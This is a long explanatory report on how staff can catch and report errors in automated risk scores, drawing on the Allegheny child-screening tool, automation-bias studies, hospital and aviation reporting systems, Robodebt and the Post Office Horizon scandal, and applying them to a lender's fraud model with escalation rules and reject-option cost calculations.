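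The analysts have one advantage over the Allegheny workers, who had to decide whether to investigate before anyone had visited the family. The analysts can call an employer or ask for another document before deciding.

### How the fault came to light

No published account seems to record who discovered the fault or when. Cheng and Chouldechova date the repair to 1 February 2019, two and a half years after the tool was introduced, and write that the call workers were not aware of the fault. There is no evidence that the workers' overrides revealed it.

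Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) summarises surveys from the tool's first seven months, in which nearly three-quarters of call workers said they occasionally came across a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they frequently did. The group was small, and the published percentages are consistent with about 18 respondents. When a score looked wrong, workers told a supervisor, checked the available data or contacted technology staff. Some of those scores may have been correct. The complaints did not get this fault fixed quickly.

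The county later added a function for workers to give feedback on surprising scores. The document doesn't give the date, so it is unclear whether the function contributed to the discovery.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services explains why faults were hard to find. The original design had about 1,000 variables, many nearly identical, each with its own piece of code. The system did not keep enough of the intermediate calculations for staff to trace a variable back to its source. The code for some variables searched the tables of finished records, but at the time of a call the information was still in temporary tables. That probably explains the false zeros, although the county does not say so.

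Managers reviewed monthly quality reports on the tool, and the county concluded that its original checks had been insufficient. By 2019 it was building software to alert it when a variable's values changed significantly. This is a better way to find such a fault than waiting for a worker to recognise it from single cases, because a count across thousands of referrals would clearly show a sudden rise in zeros.

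### Professionals who received wrong advice

Experiments have an advantage over the Allegheny studies, because researchers can decide which advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

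| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group of radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the advice was wrong. But the study compared their accuracy with correct and incorrect advice, so part of the difference comes from correct advice improving their accuracy. The researchers also gave the radiologists only correct advice before introducing any errors, and a fraud model whose alerts are wrong 71% of the time could not have such a record.

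A larger simulated study, with 223 health professionals, included a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong AI advice made the participants' diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without any advice. The review also found that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check, and it cites evidence that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often.

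Language models can also mislead their users. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced doctors made better diagnoses when they saw a model's list of possible diseases, but specialists did not improve. The less experienced doctors lost much of this benefit when the model's answers were biased towards a wrong diagnosis.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a better result from a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, such as a finding that did not appear in the heart scan report. The researchers concluded that cardiologists usually caught these errors, and that their assessments contained fewer errors overall with the model's help. However, the 6.5% counts only the fabrications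 the cardiologists reported, and they may have missed others.

A fabricated scan finding is relatively easy to catch, because a doctor can look at the report and see that the finding isn't there. A wrong overall rating of a mammogram is harder to catch because the doctor has nothing as definite to compare it with. The same is probably true of the lender's analysts. They could tell from one other record that an account age of zero was false, but would have much more trouble telling that a score of 45 should have been 30.

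Members of the public are also bad at judging whether a score is sound. Cheng and Chouldechova summarise a 2019 online experiment by Green and Chen, in which people used a risk score to help predict how defendants would behave before trial. The participants' predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they could not judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions. They also tended to assign higher risk to black defendants than to white ones. The participants had no training for the task, so the result is weaker evidence about experienced staff than the studies of doctors are.

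### Whether overrides improve decisions

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that staff should be free to contradict a model because technical faults are always possible. That is a good reason to allow overrides, but staff can also override correct scores.

Suppose the lender tells analysts to refuse applications that score 60 or more unless they find good evidence that the applicant is honest. Each month 300 applications score that high, of which 210 are fraudulent and 90 are honest. The analysts override the score on 60 of them and let them through.

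| How analysts chose the 60 | Honest applicants released | Frauds released |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 18 | 42 |
| After effective checks | 50 | 10 |

The override rate is 20% in both cases, so it can't show by itself whether overrides help. Even the effective checks would save the lender money only if releasing a fraud cost it less than five times as much as turning away an honest customer. A fair assessment should also count the harm to the customer, which doesn't appear in the lender's accounts.

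Evidence from lending gives little support for unlimited discretion. Tasche (2012), in *Bounds for rating override rates*, says the findings on how overrides affect credit ratings are mixed, and quotes one study's conclusion that widespread discretion among loan officers may not make their assessments more accurate. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most lenders' overrides are either no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged. It concludes that nobody should expect overrides to help under-represented applicants by default, even though a lender might have information about them that the model lacks.

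Some lending research can't show whether loan officers notice wrong scores. *Managers versus Machines* (2022), for example, models how officers adjust a scorecard's risk ratings but, by design, leaves out whether the borrowers later defaulted, so it can't show whether the adjustments improved the ratings.

In other fields, the results of overrides depend on what the person knows. Fogliato and colleagues cite studies of pricing and stock control in which overrides reduced overall performance. But shop managers sometimes improved on an automated ordering system because they considered handling costs that it left out. Cheng and Chouldechova describe a Kentucky study in which judges overrode a recommendation against cash bail more often for black defendants than for similar white ones.

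In Allegheny, workers investigated 62% of referrals involving Black children and 53% of other referrals. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that following the score alone would have widened this gap, to 66% and 51%. The workers also seem to have chosen well among low-scoring referrals. According to the county, 35% of the low-scoring cases they investigated led to services, compared with 45% of cases marked as mandatory. The fault had made some of those low scores wrong, which may partly explain the workers' success.

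The county still thought that its staff set aside too many high scores. Staff investigated only 61% of the referrals marked as mandatory under the first version of the tool. Many of the rest involved older children and allegations that did not seem to staff like abuse or neglect. Hospital data showed that these children had a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. Staff therefore probably rejected a sound warning in at least some of these cases, although a child-abuse investigation may not have been the right help for a troubled teenager.

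*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, shows that a score can help even when staff are free to disregard it. Researchers randomly varied whether workers had access to a risk score. Access reduced harm to children and narrowed racial disparities, even though workers did not investigate high-scoring children more often. A low rate of agreement with a model therefore does not prove that staff are using it badly. The study had no group that was required to follow the score, so it can't show whether letting staff override a score works better than making them follow it.

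The lender should let its analysts override a score when they have specific evidence that the model lacks, such as information from a call to an employer. A general feeling that an applicant is trustworthy is a much weaker reason, and it could easily favour people who resemble the analyst. When the lender learns the outcome of an overridden case, it should compare that outcome with what the score predicted.

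### Recording a reason for each override

An override log is more useful if it includes the reason for each override. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that the tool's second version requires supervisors to justify in writing any decision not to investigate a high-risk referral. Written reasons take time to read, so a lender with hundreds of overrides a month would probably also use a short list of codes.

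| Code | Example | Use for the model owner |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | The employer confirmed the job | Find out which checks most often change a decision |
| Known limit | The applicant has under six months of credit history | See whether analysts are applying the notice |
| Wrong input | Account age is zero for a nine-year customer | Investigate as a suspected error |
| Other | A short note is compulsory | Look for reasons that need a code of their own |

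The owner should study the reasons together. Tasche notes that banks commonly set bounds for their override rates and act when a rate goes outside them. He also recommends looking at the direction of the overrides. If most of them move borrowers to a worse grade, the bank should check whether its model underestimates defaults. The lender could do the same for each input. Ten "wrong input" codes for account age in a week would strongly suggest a broken link.

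Vague codes would hide such a pattern. When caseworkers in the study by Eiermann and colleagues disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much emphasis on a family's history. That may often have been true, but someone who always has a general explanation ready is less likely to check whether the history is correct. A code such as "disagree with model" would encourage the same habit, so the "wrong input" code should prompt staff to enter which input is wrong and what the correct value is.

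Requiring a reason makes disagreeing with the score more work than agreeing. In Allegheny, the clearest hint that workers followed wrong recommendations involved flags they could set aside only with a supervisor's approval. The lender should keep the form short enough to complete in a few seconds. It could also ask for a reason on a small random share of the decisions that followed the score, so that agreeing isn't always easier. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research that found that holding people accountable for their decisions reduces automation bias, but none of these studies tested reason codes.

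The log will also miss the most worrying cases, in which an analyst follows a wrong score and so has no override to explain. The owner therefore can't treat a short log as evidence that the model is working.

### What analysts need in order to notice an error

Analysts need to see the main inputs the model used, next to the records they came from. For the nine-year customer, the screen could show "Account age used by the model: 0 days" beside "Account opened: 12 March 2017". Anyone could see the contradiction in a few seconds. The opening date must come directly from the account system, because a copy that passed through the same broken link would also be wrong.

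They also need a reason to look at those records. More than 60% of Allegheny's call workers said they rarely or never searched further when a score was high. Most said they had already searched, or that the score was based on the same data. The second reason is wrong when the software has misread the data. The lender's practice sessions should therefore use a false input that analysts can find only by opening the original record.

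Analysts may be more likely to notice a wrong score if they form a view before they see it. Allegheny's workers entered the details of a call before they received the score, which may have encouraged them to think about the case independently. But Fogliato and colleagues say the evidence for asking people to decide before they see a recommendation is mixed. The lender could try this order with a few analysts before changing everyone's screen.

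Checks also take time. An analyst who handles 13 alerts in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about 35 minutes per file. In Allegheny, a typical referral took a similar amount of time, 30 to 60 minutes. If the lender halved its fraud team, analysts would have about 17 minutes per file, and phone calls to employers would probably be among the first checks they dropped.

In late 2017, staff shortages and a rise in calls led workers in Allegheny County to start sorting referrals before running the tool, putting them into piles by how serious they sounded. A week or two later, some referrals in the "not serious" pile turned out to have high scores. Front-line managers did not report the change, and the county wrote that it was lucky to have caught it. A lender that wants its staff to notice and report errors has to leave time for both in their daily targets.

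Analysts need to know that a correct override doesn't repair the model. Suppose the broken account link produces 60 extra false alarms a month. Each of ten analysts would see about six, on top of the 198 honest applicants each already sees. They might correctly release all 60 customers without realising that the cases were connected. Their good decisions could even help hide the fault, because no customer would complain about a refusal. If one analyst reported a single false zero, the owner could search every application for the same error and have the link repaired.

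## Building a simple route for reporting suspected errors

An analyst who sees a false zero will report it only if she realises it is worth reporting, can report it quickly, and believes someone will act on it.

There seems to be little research on how often staff report errors by the AI systems they use at work. Allegheny County's survey of its call workers is a small exception, but it doesn't show how many doubtful scores they reported. Most of the useful evidence comes from hospitals and aviation, which have run reporting systems for decades, and from inquiries into two government-owned computer systems where managers did not act on users' warnings.

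### Why hospital staff leave harm unreported

The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much patient harm goes unrecorded in hospitals' own systems. Both times, reviewers read the medical records of a national sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and listed the events in which care had harmed a patient. The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether they had a record of each event.

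The first study, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), covered 293 events at 189 hospitals. Every hospital had a reporting system, but staff had not reported 86% of the events. They had reported only 2 of the 18 most serious ones, which led to death or permanent disability. Hospital managers gave these explanations:

| Why staff did not report the event | Share of all events |
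|---|---|
| They usually report such events, but did not this time | 25% |
| They saw no obvious error | 12% |
| They expected the outcome or side effect | 12% |
| It did little harm, or they had put the harm right | 11% |
| It was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| Such events happen often | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
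| Not thought reportable, no further reason given | 2% |

The rows add up to slightly more than 86% because of rounding. They record managers' beliefs from about two years later, so they may not match what staff were thinking at the time. For the 25% in the top row, managers suspected that staff either were short of time or assumed a colleague would report the event.

Reporting varied by type of event. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Falls are easy to recognise and are often the focus of safety campaigns, whereas an infection develops slowly and may look like part of the illness. Managers at 34 of the hospitals told the inspectors they wanted staff to report all harm, but none of those hospitals kept a list of the events that staff had to report.

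The second study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), found that hospitals had missed 49% of events. The two studies did not measure quite the same thing, so the drop from 86% does not necessarily show a large improvement.

| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| When patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Events that hospitals answered about | 293 | 266 |
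| Where a record had to be | An incident reporting system | An incident reporting or other surveillance system |
| Recorded | 14% | 35% |
| Not recorded | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |

The 2025 figure counts events as recorded even if no member of staff reported them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, reviews of medical records picked up 54% of the recorded events and real-time monitoring of patients picked up 40%. The earlier study also counted some specialised systems, such as infection logs, so the two differ only in degree. The inspectors could not tell whether hospitals had recorded 16% of the events in the later study, perhaps because they asked in 2023 about events from 2018.

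The better comparison is therefore between the shares that hospitals definitely recorded, 14% and 35%. Hospitals seem to have become better at finding harm. A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), also describes the change as a sign of improvement. Neither study shows that nurses and doctors became more willing to report.

The reasons events went unreported had changed little. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* reports that staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because they saw them as known complications or side effects. Staff could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's illness, and for 16% they said that recording such an event was not standard practice. Some hospitals tracked only events that caused serious injury or death, or that appeared on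 an official list, according to Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026).

Fraud analysts could easily make the same judgments. An analyst who sees a false zero every day may come to regard it as a quirk of the system, and one who thinks that filing a report means claiming the model has made an error may wait until she can prove it.

### What to ask analysts to report

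The lender should therefore list things that analysts can see on the screen, and leave the question of whether they amount to an error to the model owner. Four triggers would cover most faults:

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| The score contradicts the file | The score is 90, but every input on the screen is ordinary |
| An input is wrong or missing | Account age is zero for a customer of nine years |
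| Similar cases score very differently | A couple apply separately with the same address, income and account history, and score 12 and 71 |
| Scores shift suddenly | An analyst who usually sees one or two scores of 60 or more a day sees six before lunch |

The first trigger, "contradicts the file", should apply only when nothing the model used seems to explain the score. If analysts took it to mean that the customer's papers were in order, they would report ordinary false alarms as errors.

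Similar cases can also score differently for a good reason. One of the couple might have applied from a phone that a fraud ring had used. The analyst doesn't need to rule this out before reporting, because the owner can compare all the inputs in a minute or two.

The instruction to staff could be this short:

> Press Report if a score or one of its inputs looks wrong. You don't need to know the cause or be sure there is a fault. If you have seen the same problem before, report it again unless we have told you we are fixing it. You don't need to report an alert just because the customer turned out to be honest, since about 71 in 100 alerts involve honest customers.

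Staff are asked to report repeats because hospital staff tended to leave out common events, and because a second report shows the owner that a problem is spreading. Once the owner has confirmed a fault and warned everyone, further reports add little.

Credit underwriters need the button too, because they read the applications that never became alerts. An underwriter may spot a forged payslip in an application that raised no alert. The missing alert alone doesn't prove a fault, but she should report it if an input is also wrong. The software can attach the fraud score to her report even if her screen doesn't display it.

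### The button and the form

The button belongs on the case screen, next to the score. When an analyst presses it, the software fills in everything it already knows and asks her two questions. This is her report on the nine-year customer:

| Field | Entry | Completed by |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | 48213 | Software |
| Score | 64 | Software |
| Model version | 4 | Software |
| Time of score | 13 October, 10:42 | Software |
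| What looks wrong? | "Account age shows 0 days. He has banked with us since March 2017." | Analyst |
| How urgent is it? | It may be affecting other cases now | Analyst |

The time should be when the model produced the score, because the owner needs it to find the right entry in the system's logs, and the analyst may not open the file until the next day. The software should also save a copy of the inputs, because the account system might have corrected the zero by the time anyone investigates.

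The urgency question should offer three answers: "It may be affecting other cases now", "It seems to affect only this case" and "I don't know". Someone with one file in front of her can choose between these. To pick "high, medium or low", she would have to judge the size of a problem she can't see. The owner should treat "I don't know" as urgent until someone has checked.

The form should not have fields for the cause, the type of fault or a manager's approval. If the analyst has just recorded "wrong input" as her reason for an override, the software should copy that text into the report so she doesn't have to retype it.

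Longer forms can work when people have a strong reason to complete them. Pilots and other aviation staff send NASA more than 100,000 safety reports a year, and General Aviation News (2025) gives an official estimate of 30 minutes for each. But a near collision needs more explanation than the false zero, which the analyst described in two short sentences.

### Who answers, and how soon

Each report should go to a named person on the model owner's team, with a deputy for holidays. A shared mailbox is a poor substitute, because each person who reads it may assume that a colleague is dealing with the report. The lender could promise analysts the following:

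| When | What the analyst receives |
|---|---|
| Immediately | An automatic receipt with a reference number and the name of the person responsible |
| Within one working hour, if urgent | A call or message from that person |
| Within two working days | A first answer: the score is sound, the problem is a known limit, or the team is investigating |
| When the investigation ends | What the team found and what it changed |

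No study has established the best response times. For comparison, NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* states that two analysts screen each aviation report within five working days, in a system that received about 408 reports per working day in 2023. A lender with ten fraud analysts should be able to answer faster.

The customer should not have to wait for any of this. The analyst decides the case on the other evidence, as she did for the nine-year customer, and should never refuse someone because of a score she has reported. If she has to escalate the file, she mentions the report. If her screen lets her correct the input and get a new score, she should send the report first so that the owner can see the original.

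She also shouldn't have to decide whether the law requires the lender to tell a regulator, which is hard even for specialists. In the companion memo, HHS OIG found that hospitals had reported only 5 of the 15 recorded events that federal or state rules required them to, partly because staff misunderstood the criteria.

### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how these events led to the Aviation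 Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which started in April 1976 and has since received more than 2.3 million reports.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system but does not run it. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it recognised that people would be reluctant to confide in it, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports.

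The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how the protection works. The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form, so NASA's analysts can call with questions. NASA then stamps the strip, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also removes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not use the report to take action against anyone, except for reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with names included.

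The receipt can also protect a pilot who broke a rule from a penalty. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it may still record a finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported the incident to NASA within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent and not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

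The number of reports suggests that people trust the system, and the FAA says that nobody has breached its confidentiality under NASA's management. But there is no similar group of pilots without these protections, so nobody can say how much each one adds to reporting. Some pilots may report mainly to avoid a penalty. NASA accepts that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented.

### Named or anonymous reports

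ASRS is confidential but not anonymous, because NASA can contact the sender before it deletes the name. With a fully anonymous report, nobody can ask the sender what else was on the screen or tell her what the investigation found.

Anonymity would also be hard to achieve at the lender, because the case number shows which analyst handled the file even if her name is left off the form. Ordinary reports should therefore include a name. The lender also needs a separate confidential route, without a case number, for staff who want to report a manager's conduct or who believe colleagues are hiding a fault.

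Even a named reporter needs protection, because a report about the model can reveal a mistake of her own. Suppose the analyst notices the false zeros on Thursday and realises that she refused three customers on Tuesday because of them. The owner urgently needs to know about those three people, but she has a reason to keep quiet. The lender could adapt the FAA's promise:

> We will not discipline you or mark you down in a performance review for an honest mistake that you report. This promise does not cover deliberate wrongdoing.

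A deadline like the FAA's 10 days would make little sense here, because an analyst may not realise that an old score was wrong until months later.

### Showing people that reports lead somewhere

Some people who aren't afraid to report still don't think reporting is worth the effort. Lean Blog cites research by Ethan Burris of the University of Texas at Austin, who identifies fear and futility as the two main reasons employees keep quiet. The blog's author, Mark Graban, thinks futility explains the 2025 hospital findings better than fear does. Of 48 recorded events for which the inspectors had enough information, hospitals investigated 17, and only 11 of those led to improvements. The hospital studies did not measure whether this discouraged staff, so Graban's explanation is plausible but unproven.

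NASA gives aviation staff several reasons to think that someone reads their reports. Besides the receipt and the occasional phone call, it publishes a monthly newsletter with extracts from reports and sends alerts about hazards to whoever can remove them. According to the NASA briefing, after one alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, an airport representative replied that staff would repaint an "X" to make it larger and closer to the runway edge. But in February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued only 36 alerts, so most people who report see no response beyond their receipt and the newsletter.

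The lender can do better because it has so few reporters. Besides answering each report, the owner could send all analysts and underwriters a short monthly note: "Two of you reported an account age of zero. A link had failed, and we repaired it on 15 October. One of you reported a score of 90 with ordinary inputs. The score was sound, because the phone number appeared on five other applications." Analysts would also learn from the second example that a shared phone number can raise a score.

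### Robodebt: staff warned managers, but the scheme continued

Good forms and prompt receipts do not help if the people in charge have decided not to listen. From 2015, an Australian government scheme called Robodebt demanded money from current and former welfare recipients. It took each person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare agency. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income in the second half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The scheme could then treat the benefits as a debt.

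Robodebt used a simple calculation rather than a statistical model, but staff who worked with its results could see that some were wrong. According to the Canberra Times, Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services, had told staff that the way of calculating debts had not changed. Colleen Taylor, a long-serving employee, wrote to her in January 2017 to say that Campbell was being misled. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, names an assistant director who had already raised concerns in 2014, before the scheme began, about the lack of testing.

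Another employee told the later inquiry that managers had said questioning policy was not his role. Johnson (2023) reports anonymous submissions in which front-line staff said that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. Nobody could test those accounts as the inquiry tested its named witnesses. The scheme ended only in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

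The people who received the warnings had no duty to investigate and answer them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for front-line staff to give feedback, and said that management should have constructive processes to "review and respond to staff feedback". It also recommended consulting front-line staff while designing new programmes.

These changes might not have been enough. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that 12 current and former officials committed 97 breaches of the public service code. The findings against Campbell included creating a culture that prevented people from properly raising problems. In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one of them by intentionally misleading officers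 in another department who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. When managers have a strong interest in a system, staff need a way to report errors to someone those managers don't control.

### Horizon: each user seemed to be the only one

In 1999, the UK Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu's UK arm. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of its branches, and the Post Office made them repay shortfalls that Horizon showed in their accounts. Bugs in the software had made Horizon show some shortfalls that did not exist.

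Many sub-postmasters reported the problem to a helpline, and many later said staff had told them nobody else was having it. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called 91 times. The Post Office sued him for the missing money, and he went bankrupt. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The High Court ruled in 2019 that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times, and Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

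Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chaired the public inquiry, concluded in the first volume of his report, published in July 2025, that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that Horizon's data was accurate.

For more than a decade, sub-postmasters had no one independent to report to who would compare reports from different branches. Each complaint looked like one person's bad bookkeeping, and the organisation judging it had an interest in defending the system. Sub-postmasters also had no protection like the FAA's. If they reported a shortfall, the Post Office could demand the money from them or treat the shortfall as theft.

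The owner could make the same mistake of assuming that the model is right and the user is confused, although the lender's analysts don't risk prison when they report a score. An analyst who sent six reports in a month might start to look like a nuisance. The owner should check the inputs before questioning her judgment, and should never tell her that nobody else has a problem without first searching the other reports.

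### Who should receive the reports

The model owner's team can check a report fastest, because it has the logs and knows how the model works. But its members may be reluctant to admit that they missed a fault. An independent recipient has less reason to dismiss a report, but usually can't fix the fault. ASRS, for example, has no authority to correct a hazard and depends on other organisations to do so, according to the NASA briefing.

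The lender can get most of both benefits by sending each report to the model owner's team and automatically copying it to validators who don't work for the owner. The validators don't need to investigate every report. Once a month, they would look for overdue answers and for similar reports that the owner had closed one at a time. An analyst who disagreed with an answer could ask them for a second opinion. They also need the authority to take a serious concern to senior management and to ask for the model to be switched off while someone investigates. A small lender without validators could give this role to internal audit or to a director who isn't responsible for the model.

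All reports should go into one list. In the 2012 study, 132 of the 189 hospitals had specialised reporting systems in addition to the general one, and the staff responsible for patient safety could not access information about a quarter of events. HHS OIG does not attribute this to the number of systems, but separate records make it easier to miss a pattern. Allegheny's workers took their doubts about scores to different people, so no one person necessarily heard about every case.

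Analysts should still be free to ring the owner or mention a problem to a supervisor. Whoever hears about it then enters it in the same list. The only exception is the confidential route, where the person who runs it should pass on the details of any suspected fault without the reporter's name.

### Giving analysts time to report

Reporting takes little time. If each of the ten analysts sent one report a week and spent five minutes on it, including any follow-up questions, the team would use less than four hours a month. But an analyst with 13 alerts to clear by the end of the day may still put off a report, especially if her manager ranks staff by the number of files they close. One Robodebt compliance officer told the royal commission that his office ranked staff against each other on a spreadsheet.

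The lender should count reporting as part of the job and subtract the time it takes from the analyst's daily target. The software records when an analyst opens and sends the form, so it can subtract that time automatically, along with a fixed allowance for follow-up calls. The lender should not pay a bonus for each report, because that would encourage analysts to send in ordinary false alarms.

A target for the total number of reports would be equally unhelpful. Hospital managers told HHS OIG that a rise in reports could mean either that more events were happening or that staff were reporting more of them. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA welcomed a surge in reports in 2023 as a good sign, which it may well have been. If the lender's analysts sent 40 reports in October and 10 in November, the owner might have repaired the broken link,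 or the analysts might have given up on getting an answer. The owner can ask the analysts why they sent fewer.

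## Passing hard cases to someone better placed to decide

The analyst passed the application with the shared phone number to a senior investigator because she couldn't settle it herself. The lender has to decide beforehand which cases go to a senior investigator, and keep the number low enough for the investigator to read each one properly.

### Escalation rules that take seconds to apply

An analyst with 35 minutes for a file can't spend five of them wondering whether to pass it on. These four rules would cover most of the lender's hard cases:

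| Escalate when | Send to | Answer due | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is 60 or more but every check supports the applicant, or it is under 20 but a document looks forged | Senior investigator on duty | Four working hours | The deputy takes the case |
| The limits notice covers the applicant, and the check it recommends hasn't settled the case | Senior investigator on duty | One working day | The deputy takes the case |
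| The analyst has doubts, and the loan is over 20,000 or a refusal would put a fraud marker on the person's credit file | Fraud manager | One working day | Hold the loan, record no marker and tell the customer about the delay |
| The decision needs a power the analyst lacks, such as opening another customer's file | Whoever holds that power | One working day | The head of fraud assigns someone |

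The amounts and deadlines are starting points that the lender would adjust. The second rule applies only after the analyst has made the recommended check, because senior staff could not read all 545 alerts a month about people with short credit histories.

Without a default, a case can sit in someone's inbox while the customer waits. Automatic refusal would penalise honest applicants for a staff absence, and automatic release would let frauds through on busy days. Holding the loan is easier to undo, but the man buying a van may lose it to another buyer. If neither the recipient nor the deputy has answered by the end of the second working day, the analyst should decide on the evidence in the file. If she lacks the authority, the head of fraud has to decide.

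The rules should apply equally to releases and refusals. In Allegheny, staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory flag but not to follow one, which made following the score easier.

### Cases the software can pick

Software can also choose cases for a person to look at, as the lender's threshold already does crudely. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons for a model to abstain. Ambiguity rejection covers cases where the inputs fit more than one answer, such as an application with a score close to the threshold. Novelty rejection covers cases unlike those in the training data.

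A rule for passing on cases with scores near the threshold will miss many unfamiliar ones. When the lender began taking applications through car dealers, the model could have given some of those applications a score of 2, far below the threshold, although it had never processed anything similar. To catch these cases, the software needs a separate measure of how much an application's inputs differ from those of past applications.

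The software can check all 100,000 applications, including the 97,220 that no fraud analyst sees, but it has no information about a forged payslip or an evasive employer. The lender therefore needs both methods, and has to fit the cases from both into the same reviewers' hours.

### When a second opinion is worth its cost

Suppose that releasing a fraud costs the lender 1,000, refusing an honest customer costs 100, and a senior review costs 40. Let *p* be the probability of fraud after the analyst has made her own checks. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are:

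- **Release:** 1,000*p*
- **Refuse:** 100(1 − *p*)
- **Escalate:** 40

Escalating is cheaper than releasing when 40 < 1,000*p*, which means *p* is above 4%. It is cheaper than refusing when 40 < 100(1 − *p*), which means *p* is below 60%. The analyst should therefore escalate when *p* is between 4% and 60%.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If this one wrongly releases 10% of frauds and wrongly refuses 10% of honest customers, the cost of escalating becomes:

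40 + 0.1 × 1,000*p* + 0.1 × 100(1 − *p*) = 50 + 90*p*

This is less than 1,000*p* when *p* is above 50 ÷ 910, or 5.5%. It is less than 100(1 − *p*) when *p* is below 50 ÷ 190, or 26%. The range shrinks quickly as the reviewer gets worse:

| Reviewer's error rate | Escalate when the chance of fraud is |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% to 60% |
| 10% | 5.5% to 26% |
| 20% | 7.3% to 14% |
| 28% or more | Never |

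The costs matter as much as the error rate. On these figures, a lender with no reviewer would do best to refuse anyone whose chance of fraud is above 9%, which would turn away about ten honest people for each fraud at that level. The threshold is this low because a lost customer is valued at only 100. If the lender also counted the harm to the customer and used 300, the range for a reviewer with a 10% error rate would run from 7.5% to 62%, and many more people would have their cases reviewed before being refused.

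The calculation also depends on calibration, since a score of 82 that really means 70% would put cases in the wrong place. The lender has to apply it after the analyst's checks, not to scores alone, because nearly all of the 2,480 alerts that score under 60 would qualify for referral if the reviewer were perfect, and the checks move many of them out of the referral range. If the employer can't confirm the job, the chance of fraud rises from 29% to 76%, and the analyst can refuse. If the employer confirms it, the chance falls only to about 20%, so she needs more evidence before releasing.

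The model owner can do this algebra for the analysts and use it to test the four rules on past cases. If only 2 in 100 cases escalated under one rule were fraud, releasing all 100 would have cost 2,000, while reviewing them cost at least 4,000. The owner should then narrow the rule.

### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The idea of a model that declines to answer dates back to C. K. Chow in 1957, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two possible answers. If a mistake costs 1 and declining costs *c*, where *c* is less than a half, the model should:

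- answer "fraud" if *p* is above 1 − *c*
- answer "honest" if *p* is below *c*
- decline if *p* lies between them.

With *c* at 0.2, the model declines to decide when its predicted probability is between 20% and 80%. The lender's range of 4% to 60% comes from the same reasoning, with different costs for the two mistakes.

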